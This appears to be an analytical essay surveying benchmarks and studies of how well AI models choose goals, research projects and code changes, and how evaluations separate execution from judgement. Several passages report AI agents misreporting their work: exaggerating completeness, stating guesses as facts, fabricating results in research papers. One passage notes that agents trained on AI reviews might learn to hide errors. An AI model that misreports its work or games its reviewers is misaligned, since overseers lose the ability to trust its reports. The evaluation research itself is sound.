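Anthropic reached similar conclusions about later models. In June it judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and in July it judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reported from examples of internal use that Claude often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. Claude also made some strategic mistakes, such as repeating actions that weren't working.

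Neither priorities nor taste is on the September list, but their absence doesn't show that Claude had improved at them. The examples came from everyday use, where employees mostly give Claude a task, so a poor choice of goal would rarely come up.

The same card reports results on CoBench, an internal test in which Claude has to diagnose a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, using the code, logs, documents and internal messages from that time. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it takes Mythos 5.1's result as further evidence that the model can't do so. CoBench is a good test of investigation with realistic context, but Claude doesn't choose which problem to diagnose.

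METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 came closer to measuring judgment. The model did especially well in a contest to train a small language model efficiently, where it could measure its progress. It was below expert level at open-ended research with a written report and at evaluating conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model was still below experts at what researchers call judgment or taste, including predicting what will work and creating its own ways to get feedback. METR called the assessment preliminary because it had only ten working days for its tests and relied mostly on information from Anthropic.

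A later card reported similar weaknesses outside coding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology exercises. The model overestimated the novelty of ideas that differed only slightly from existing work, and it was poor at telling which technical details mattered. Those mistakes would make it harder to choose a good research project in any field.

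### Does choosing goals matter most?

An obvious objection to Anthropic's evidence is that people still do the most important part, which is choosing the problems. If Claude can't tell which problems are worth solving, it may be a very capable assistant but unable to drive AI research by itself. Anthropic answers that big new ideas come years apart and that most progress is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work.

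Anthropic gives two readings of the trend. The conservative one assumes that Claude never develops good research taste. People would then spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, and Claude would do the rest, so each person could steer far more projects than before. If setting directions were 5% of the work and the rest took no human time, one person could steer up to 20 times as much.

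That ceiling falls quickly if people have to do anything else. If they also spent 15% of the original work time reviewing results, it would drop to 5 times. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. That surplus makes it more important to choose well between ideas.

Experiments also need computing power. In April, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported from Mythos Preview would make research progress less than twice as fast. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. So the conservative reading, that research can speed up a lot while people still choose the goals, looks plausible.

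The weak-to-strong project suggests that an agent can also make up for poor taste by trying so many ideas that some of them work. Wen and colleagues even question whether an agent needs taste if it can explore a diverse enough set of ideas. Trying many ideas worked when each training run took less than two hours and a score showed which ideas had succeeded. METR expects feedback in much of AI research to be slower and more expensive, so a team that can afford only three large experiments still has to choose them carefully.

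On Anthropic's less conservative reading, Claude's judgment is improving too, and taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. The company compares it to explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, which models also used to be bad at. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test fits this reading, but the model was choosing steps toward someone else's goal. The comparison is also imperfect because people can tell within seconds whether a model has explained a joke, while it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, which makes taste harder to train and measure.

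## How well models choose what to change, build or research

It can take months to find out whether a project was worth doing, so most tests of goal selection compare a model's choices with those of experts. A model can lose points for a good choice that the experts didn't make. The tests differ in how much they leave the model to decide. Some offer a short list of proposed fixes, while others give only a research question.

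### Choosing what to change in code

*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks built from freelance software jobs on the website Upwork. In the manager tasks, a model read several proposals for the same job and had to pick the one the real manager had picked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, was right on 44.9% of these in the public part of the benchmark. It completed 26.2% of the tasks where it had to write the code itself, but the two scores aren't really comparable, because a model can pick the right proposal by luck. The manager tasks test a fairly small choice, because someone had already decided that the job was worth paying for and the model only chose how to do it.

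*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the decision to the agent. It uses 100 large refactorings, or reorganizations of code, from 87 open-source projects. Developers had edited an average of 92 files per refactoring. The agent gets one of two prompts. The detailed prompt averages 1,921 characters and describes the refactoring and the reasons for it. The other averages 38 characters and names only an area to improve, such as internal organization and naming.

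A model wrote about 81 rules per task to detect code patterns that the developers had removed or introduced. An agent's score is the share of these rules that its code satisfies, or zero if its changes break the project's tests.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Follow the detailed instruction | 69.6% |
| Improve the named area | 7.9% |
| Write a plan for the area, then carry it out | 15.1% |
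| Write several plans, then carry out the one closest to the developers' refactoring | 20.6% |

No other agent scored above 7.9% when it went straight to work on the named area. With the detailed instruction, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini scored 34.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.1%, and the other two models scored lower. GPT-5.2 was ahead partly because it broke the tests less often.

In the last row of the table, a model judge that had seen the detailed instruction picked the plan. This method is impractical because the judge needs the answer in advance, but it shows that GPT-5.2 could sometimes produce a plan closer to the developers' choice than its first one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better with the judge (10.1%) than with a single plan (10.7%).

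The fall from 69.6% to 7.9% exaggerates how badly GPT-5.2 chose. A large project has many things worth tidying, and Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't credit every valid refactoring. They also didn't measure how often two developers given the same 38-character prompt would choose the same refactoring, and such agreement could well be rare.

But some of the choices were clearly poor. When Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the agents' changes, they found one that was supposed to improve organization and naming but only corrected typos in class names. Others added a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of import statements (lines that load code from elsewhere), or replaced text across the project and left it broken. Agents that planned first made changes two to three times larger, so part of the problem may be that agents make small edits unless someone asks for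 larger ones.

An agent that takes over a project has more information to work with. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the project, a new request and the history of earlier conversations. The agents have to work out which requirements still apply, update them and make the changes, which the researchers then test. In some runs, the researchers supply the correct requirements to see which difficulties remain. This tests goal inference, because the user has already said what they want, even if some of it was many conversations ago.

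None of these three benchmarks tests how well a model decides which feature a team should build next or how to order a backlog (the list of work a team hasn't started). Those decisions depend on customers, costs and what else the team could do with its time, so choosing the right refactoring would be only weak evidence that a model could make them well.

### Judging research proposals

More of the direct evidence about choosing projects concerns research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, most of which it had derived from human researchers' proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed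 their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

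Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching the chosen answer on 60% of the pairs. The lowest score was about 41%. Every model except Fable 5, including the newer Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Small differences between these scores mean very little, because a model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. A score slightly below half therefore doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. Even Fable 5's lead could be luck, since the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, with a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time, and luck is less likely to explain both rises.

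The models' judgments also depended on the order of the two proposals, and swapping them could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models often chose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

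A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* asked whether the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments while the models couldn't. This is a fair objection to comparing 60% with 77%, because the people behind the human figure had discussed their scores with a colleague. Baig and colleagues also removed the pairs that people had the most trouble agreeing on. A researcher working alone, with those pairs included, might do little better than the models.

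An earlier test, *TastyBench* (2025), used citations instead of expert opinion. Models compared 38 published papers about training language models with reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked whether the resulting ranking matched how quickly each paper had gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did badly. Telling them to predict citations didn't help, and longer summaries helped little.

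Those results are hard to interpret. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, and they warn that citations may reflect a famous author or access to computing power more than a good choice of project. Every paper in the set also had at least 20 citations, so the models never had to recognize a project that would fail.

### Coming up with research ideas

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read research literature from up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. It then compared the proposals with papers that people published in those fields in 2026. Taken together, the proposals covered the tasks and methods that people went on to work on, but they rarely matched the papers' specific approaches and research plans.

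This scoring method has the same weakness as *CodeTaste*, because it counts even a brilliant idea as a miss if nobody pursued it. To check for this, the researchers had experts compare the AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in likelihood of success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

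Older models had a similar problem. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in one experiment judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel but less feasible than those of human researchers. Carrying out an idea can reveal problems that nobody noticed on paper. When experts carried out the ideas in the experiment, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher.

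The review also describes a study in which agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. That fits the weak-to-strong project, where Claude agents settled on similar ideas unless researchers gave them different starting directions. Both findings can be consistent with the broad coverage in *IdeaTaste*, because thousands of proposals can cover a field even if a single agent would keep returning to the same few ideas.

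### Agents on unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry a project from question to paper. They gave an agent the central question from each of two AI papers that weren't yet public, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data given to a model that analyzes tables.

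Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in a scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model use, more credits for experiments, and web access. It could check how much time and money it had left and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. As in *IdeaTaste*, the agents could find a sensible direction but couldn't turn it into a good study.

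Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

- Poor judgment about what counts as good research. The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and then presented weak negative results as findings.
- Uncreative responses to problems. When reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.
- Failure to start again. The agent working on data detection considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It never changed its overall approach after that, although it had more than 100 hours left.
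- Poor use of time and money. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
- Forgotten instructions. The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but stopped after five. Both papers also broke the nine-page limit.

The failures of judgment and backtracking are more relevant here than forgetting a page limit, because an agent that forgets a page limit might still be good at choosing goals. The question was fixed, but the agents had to decide which version of it was worth pursuing, what evidence would settle it, and when to retry an approach. They started with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after weak tests, so they ended up with the least interesting ones. The reviewer of the table-data paper objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that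 no such signal could work.

To check whether the scaffold had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. This time it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left little for a larger experiment or for writing.

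After some trial runs, the researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems. This looks a lot like the mistake the agents made in their research.

The study is small, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred those. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They published the reviews and logs so others can check, but held back the agent's paper and detailed logs for the project that wasn't yet public.

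Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the scores were low and the criticisms were detailed. But the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing, which probably encouraged them to write up negative results. Stronger models have also come out since. Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand, and the median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would get at least a weak accept, so the result wasn't very surprising.

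A larger study that gave agents more guidance had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied a published paper, an unpublished idea for a follow-up, and a list of conditions the follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

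The scientists had chosen the direction, so these failures can't come from a poor choice of topic. Invented results are mostly a problem of execution and honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found much less of this in their two main runs, where subagents misreported results five times and the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. An agent that can't reliably carry out an open-ended project will also struggle to learn whether the project was a good idea.

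### Research with a measurable target

Agents do far better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the study mentioned earlier in which Claude reduced ten known alignment failures, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to come up with methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' and still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen.

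Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also gave the agent the researchers' ideas as a starting point, which didn't improve the results. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. But starting directions from people helped a lot in the weak-to-strong project, though perhaps more by adding variety than by passing on expertise.

The comparison with the 28 researchers was uneven because the researchers had to propose a method in one attempt, while the agents could train a model, look at its scores and try something else. The agents could therefore win even if their first ideas were worse. People had also chosen the problems and benchmarks.

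In *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, the research problem was also fixed and a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts. Models can be very good at choosing the next experiment when the problem is clear and still be unable to tell which of two problems is worth the next six months of work.

### Do the models lack context?

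A model may choose badly because it doesn't know what the experts know. If so, giving it more information should lead to better choices.

Giving models more information had mixed effects in the research tests. In *TASTE*, the scoring guide given to the human researchers helped most models. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5, and models often used the examples to guess which techniques particular researchers liked. Showing models the question behind a pair of proposals seems to have made their judgments worse. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could search the literature and had reviews listing most of the main faults in their papers, but the agents didn't use this information well.

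Experts also know things that are hard to put in a prompt. Baig and colleagues analyzed the researchers' discussions and found that 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave. People build these expectations over years of watching experiments succeed and fail. Another 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, which a model with good search tools could probably find.

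Missing context is a more convincing explanation for the low scores in *CodeTaste*. Developers often refactor code because they are about to add a feature or keep running into the same bug, but the agents couldn't know those reasons. Thillen and colleagues removed the commit history and blocked internet access to stop agents from looking up the answer, which also hid evidence of the problems developers had been having. The detailed instruction doesn't test this explanation, because it tells the agent which refactoring to make. A better test would give the agent the team's recent bug reports and plans but let it choose the change.

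The same could be true inside companies. Anthropic's employees said that one of Claude Mythos Preview's weaknesses was understanding the organization's priorities, and many of those priorities may exist only in conversations the model had no access to.

### Is there too little feedback in training?

Developers can train a model to write code by running tests on its output, which takes minutes and shows fairly clearly whether the code works. Training a model to choose projects is much harder, because the feedback is slow and nobody finds out what would have happened with a different project. If this is the main problem, models should be good at choices with quick, measurable results and bad at other choices.

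The evidence mostly fits. Models beat experts in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' study and in *TasteVal*, but they failed at open-ended papers and did little better than chance at ranking proposals. Claude often improved on researchers' weaker choices in Anthropic's next-step experiment, which included problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

The same pattern could also arise because a measurable target gives an agent feedback while it works. The agent can try ten bad ideas and keep the eleventh without being able to tell beforehand which one is good. Researchers could test whether training has improved the model's judgment by asking it to predict which of two methods will score higher before either is run. If it predicts no better than chance, its success comes from trial and error.

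Agents also need feedback in a form they can use while they work. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and many of its criticisms matched those of the human experts. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

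Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, developers could use them to train agents, which might lead to fast progress. Their experiment can't show whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The results of *TASTE* are discouraging, although judging a finished paper may be easier than judging a proposal.

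*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, so the results could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Training on unreliable reviews could make this worse, because an agent rewarded for convincing its reviewers might get better at writing papers with errors they miss.

### Do the experts disagree?

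If experts disagree about which project is better, a model can't match all of them, and a low score may reflect their disagreement rather than the model's poor judgment. The 53% agreement in *TASTE* suggests that this affects scores a lot for ordinary pairs of proposals.

It explains much less of the gap on the 92 selected pairs. As a rough model, suppose each pair has one proposal that the field as a whole would prefer, and that each expert picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both pick it or both miss it:

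*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77

This gives *q* ≈ 0.87. A model that always picked the field's favorite would match the benchmark's answers about 87% of the time, because the expert who supplied the answers would have picked something else the other 13% of the time. Disagreement among experts can therefore explain only part of the gap between the best model's score of 60% and a perfect score. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5 picked the field's favorite about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for the experts.

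The assumptions favor the experts. Researchers who share the same training may agree for reasons that have little to do with a proposal's quality, and all ten experts came from two organizations. Baig and colleagues also attribute 21% of the disagreements to differences over how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. When experts weigh these criteria differently, there may be no single proposal they all prefer that a model could identify.

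Disagreement probably affected the results more in *CodeTaste* and *IdeaTaste*, which compare models' choices with what people happened to do. It seems to have mattered much less in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the graders criticized tiny datasets and conclusions that didn't follow from the results, flaws that few researchers would defend.

Expert disagreement also makes the feedback problem worse. Putting the original 53% agreement into the same equation gives *q* ≈ 0.62, so a single researcher's first opinion would be wrong on nearly four pairs out of ten. A model trained on such opinions would learn slowly. A majority vote of nine researchers would raise the accuracy only to about 77%, and would require nine times as many opinions. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the confident judgments gave more reliable answers, but ten researchers produced only 92 usable pairs, far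 fewer than developers would normally want for training.

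## How evaluations can separate execution from judgement about goals

Suppose agent A understands what the user wants on 90% of tasks and writes correct code for 60% of those, while agent B understands what the user wants on 60% of tasks and writes correct code for 90% of those. If a misunderstood task never passes the hidden tests, both agents have a resolve rate of 54%.

If agents A and B both score 54%, they may still need different improvements. If they understood every task and coded as well as before, A would resolve 60% and B would resolve 90%. Asking better questions would therefore help A slightly and B a lot, but a developer who saw only the 54% scores couldn't tell. Goal selection has the same problem, because an agent that completes a worthless project and one that botches a valuable project both produce nothing useful.

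An evaluation can separate execution from judgement about goals by measuring the agent's understanding separately from its code, or by changing what the agent knows while keeping everything else the same. *SWE-Clar*, from October 2026, does both.

### Two runs from the same conversation

The researchers started with freelance software jobs on Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. They turned 100 of them into tasks that an agent can complete on one machine, with invented records in place of the clients' data. Each task begins with an incomplete request and a folder of files, then proceeds as follows:

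1. The agent reads the files and questions a simulated client that holds the full requirements. It can ask as many questions as it likes but can't write code yet.
2. When the agent decides it is ready, the researchers freeze everything it has learned, including the conversation and what it found in the files.
3. Two separate runs start from this frozen context. In one, the agent writes the software without further help from the client, and it passes only if the software meets every acceptance test. In the other, it answers three to seven questions about what the software should do.

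The 100 tasks have 512 questions in total. A model judge compares each answer with a reference and gives it one point if it is correct, half a point if it leaves out something important, and no points if it contradicts the requirements or contains no real answer. The clarification score is the average of these points.

The runs have to be separate because the questions contain hints. In the paper's made-up example, one question might be which cancellations qualify for a refund. An agent that read this before coding would learn that some cancellations don't qualify, even if it would never have thought to ask the client.

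| Model | Tasks passed | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

The pass rates have margins of error of 9 or 10 points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to extract the requirements from the original client conversations and to help write the tests. Two people with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

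Models with higher clarification scores usually passed more tasks (correlation 0.89). This could mean that stronger models are better at both, so the researchers also compared answers and code for each requirement.

### Correct answers and faulty code

Each question has tests for the same requirement. When an agent answered correctly, its code passed those tests 86.3% to 91.3% of the time, depending on the model. The range was 73.0% to 88.2% for partial answers and 33.9% to 68.4% for incorrect ones. An agent that understands a requirement is therefore more likely to build it properly, but the code often passed even when the agent had explained the requirement wrongly.

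For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent gave a correct answer but its code failed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if the historical data was malformed, but return empty results if it was valid and empty. But its code converted the input to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program never reported the error.

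The opposite also happened in another task, where Luna explained how a filter should work but didn't mention what the program should do when nothing matched. The judge marked the answer as partial, but the code correctly returned an empty list. Luna may have known what to do in that case and left it out of the answer, or worked it out while coding.

Execution seems to account for a larger share of the remaining failures in stronger models. The published figures imply that GPT-6 Astra had correctly explained about 68% of the requirements its code failed to meet, compared with about 34% for Luna.

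However, these percentages may overstate how many failures were purely coding mistakes, because asking about a case draws the agent's attention to it. An agent might know how to handle an empty dictionary when asked but never consider the case while coding. Researchers could test this by giving the agent its own answers when it codes and counting how many failures disappear.

### Where GPT-5.6 Luna lost 94 points

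The researchers also tested two models with no client to question, and again with the full requirements from the start. The tasks, files and tests were the same each time.

| What the agent had | Luna: tasks passed | Luna: requirements passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No client | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| A client to question | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
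| Full requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Without a client, Luna fell 94 points short of passing every task. These points divide into three parts:

94 = (49 − 6) + (75 − 49) + (100 − 75) = 43 + 26 + 25

Luna recovered 43 points by asking questions and would have recovered another 26 with the full requirements. It failed the remaining 25 tasks even with full information, so these count as execution failures. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the corresponding figures are 34, 32 and 29, for a total of 95.

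This interpretation assumes that Luna understands the full requirements once it has them and that the tests accept every valid solution. Luna mostly understands the requirements, but its clarification score in that condition was 93.1%, so some of the 25 failures may still have been misunderstandings. If the tests reject some valid solutions, some of the failures may also be grading errors.

The 26 points are meant to measure the information that Luna failed to get from the client, and unasked questions are probably their main cause. On average, the nine models ended their conversations with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully revealed. When the client had fully revealed a requirement, Luna later explained it incorrectly only 3.0% of the time and partially 14.9% of the time. Some of the points could still come from Luna misusing answers it received, or from a written specification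 being easier to follow than a long conversation.

Each part is also a net change across 100 tasks, and an agent can pass a task in one condition and fail it in another by chance. The 95% intervals are 33 to 53 points for the gain from asking and 14 to 37 points for the further gain from full requirements.

A task can fail for two reasons at once. If Luna never learned about a requirement and would also have written a bug, supplying the requirement doesn't make the task pass, so the calculation counts it only as an execution failure. In *SWE-RPG*, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues labelled each failed run by its earliest mistake, which hides later coding errors. The same agent could therefore seem to have mostly execution problems by one method and mostly requirement problems by the other.

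The result also depends on whether you count whole tasks or individual requirements. Each task has about five requirements and fails if the software misses even one. When requirements are counted individually, Luna's score fell by 62.5 points without a client. Asking questions recovered 45.2 of those points, full information would have recovered another 10.5, and 6.8 remained. Questions therefore recovered 72% of the loss, compared with 46% when whole tasks are counted. A client who needs finished software would care more about the task figures, while a developer trying to improve the agent would probably learn more from the individual requirements.

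### What each design isolates

Researchers have separated these abilities in several other ways. The table compares them by what they hold fixed.

| Design | Example | What stays fixed | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task with varied information | Kim and colleagues | The task, code and hidden tests | Goal inference, from the loss when details are missing |
| Two runs from a frozen context | *SWE-Clar* | Everything the agent learned beforehand | Understanding in one run, execution in the other |
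| Staged references | Zhou and colleagues | The task and the reference requirements and plan | The stage where a run first went wrong, though not necessarily the cause of failure |
| Instructed and open tracks | Thillen and colleagues | The code, tests and scoring rules | Execution when the agent is told the change, goal selection when it isn't |
| Paired choices | Baig and colleagues | Both proposals, with no work to carry out | Judgment between goals that someone else proposed |
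| Next-step comparisons | Anthropic's test on its researchers' sessions | The goal and the work so far | Choice of method |

Only the open track and the paired choices test goal selection. In the open track, an agent has to find something worth changing and then change it, so a low score could still come from bad code. That doesn't seem to have been the main problem in *CodeTaste*, because Thillen and colleagues found that the best model's open-track changes rarely broke the project's tests. The model scored badly mostly because it made different changes from the developers.

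Paired choices require no execution, but the answer key can still depend on how well the work was executed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labeled them with the soundness scores that reviewers had given the papers. A model has to judge the idea from the proposal, whereas the reviewers had seen the finished work. If a team had a good idea but ran its experiments badly, the label could count the idea as a bad one.

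A model might also pick the right option without understanding the problem. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests choices between two options during long tasks, checked for this by showing four models only the options. In one set of engineering questions, the models picked the right option 76% to 86% of the time, perhaps because it was more detailed or better written. After the researchers filtered out the easy questions, the models picked it 35% to 64% of the time. Without this kind of check, a high score could reflect a preference for good writing rather than good judgment.

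### Tests that reject good solutions or accept bad ones

If a request has two reasonable readings and the hidden tests accept only one, an agent that chooses the other gets the same score as an agent that wrote broken code. One remedy is to give the agent more information, as Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* does by including a list of requirements with each problem. This makes the tests fairer, but it removes much of the need to infer the goal.

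*SWE-Clar* keeps the request vague and lets the agent get the missing details by asking. It checked that its tests accepted a second correct solution to each task that used different code, and that they caught a solution with one deliberate mistake. These checks are useful, but one alternative solution per task can't cover every reasonable reading of the request.

Overly lenient tests cause the opposite error, because an agent can misunderstand the goal and still pass. Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After they corrected for these tests and for errors in how the benchmark read its test logs, 24.4% of leaderboard entries changed rank.

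### Simulated users

*SWE-Clar* doesn't limit the number of questions or count the client's time in the score, so an agent could do well by asking far more questions than most clients would tolerate.

The simulated client also gives better answers than many real ones would. A second model checked each reply before the agent saw it and sent back 561 of 4,418 drafts for revision. About 54% of the returned drafts were wrong, so at least 7% of the client's replies would have misled the agent without the check. In a benchmark without this check, some of the failures blamed on the agent probably come from the simulated user.

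In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, probably in part because some clients hadn't decided on them yet. Where a client changed their mind, the researchers used the final version. The simulated client knows the final requirements from the beginning, so Luna probably gained more by asking (43 points) than it would with real clients.

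The simulated client is less helpful than a real one in one respect. If an agent asks for all the requirements at once, the simulated client tells it to pick a topic first, while a real client might just send a document listing them.

### Model judges

Model judges can mislabel the behavior a benchmark is meant to measure. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), people labeled 40 messages without seeing the model judges' labels and agreed with the judges on 33. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Agreement was lowest for messages that shared or asked for information, at four out of seven. In two of the seven disagreements overall, the judges' label led a scripted teammate to give in, so the tested model passed.

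A second judge agreed with the main one on 81% of more than 51,000 messages. But both were Claude models, so they could make the same mistakes.

High agreement between reviewers can also mean very little if almost every case gets the same label. For *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged whether 200 agent actions were correct. They agreed on 95.5%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.173 (1 would be perfect). Both marked nearly every action correct, and they disagreed about which few weren't.

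Luna was one of the models tested in *SWE-Clar*, and it also played the client, checked the client's replies and judged the answers. *SWE-Clar* reports that the judge's labels agreed with human labels on the samples that people reviewed. The pass rates are less exposed to any bias from Luna's overlapping roles because they come from running the software.

### One past decision as the right answer

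Benchmarks such as *CodeTaste* can penalize a good choice because it differs from what people did. *DelegationBench* shows how much a strict definition of a match can affect a conclusion. Under a strict matching rule, models that reproduced the expected actions more often in one test tended to choose to act less often in another, a strong correlation of −0.76. After reviewers decided which actions were equivalent, the correlation shrank to −0.24 and was no longer statistically significant.

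Even the reviewers' standard may have been too narrow for judging an agent's choices. The reviewers rated six of the agents' actions as safer than the expected ones because those actions affected less, but still marked them as not equivalent, so an agent would lose points for choosing the more careful action.

In *IdeaTaste*, proposals that matched no published paper were weaker on average, but not always. One reviewer gave a real 2026 paper an overall score of 25 out of 100 and guessed that an AI had written it, while an unmatched AI proposal scored 50. Checking for a published match may be good enough for comparing models across thousands of proposals, but it is a poor way to judge a single idea.

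Accepted code isn't always a good standard. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), reviewers checked the changes that projects had originally accepted, and the final reference solution differed from the accepted change in 80% of tasks. In one case, an automated check found a security hole in the accepted code.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also decided which faults would make them reject a change. An agent whose change has any of these faults gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of everything it got right, including style.

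Some criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning things the agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, the request might describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the reported case has met the literal request but probably not the user's goal. Because these criteria are separate from the rest, their results could show how often agents miss an implicit requirement. The overall score can't show this, since an agent also gets zero for broken code.

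The grading methods, which Cognition described in June for the first version, address several of the problems above. If an agent's solution works but uses function names or error messages the tests don't expect, a model adapts the tests. Task authors also check the grading by trying to write a valid alternative solution that it rejects and a lazy one that it accepts.

Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. Cognition treats this failure as evidence that the agent understood the problem. It's fairly weak evidence, because a test that calls a function the agent has just added would fail on the old code no matter what it checked. But the check catches tests that pass even without the agent's changes.

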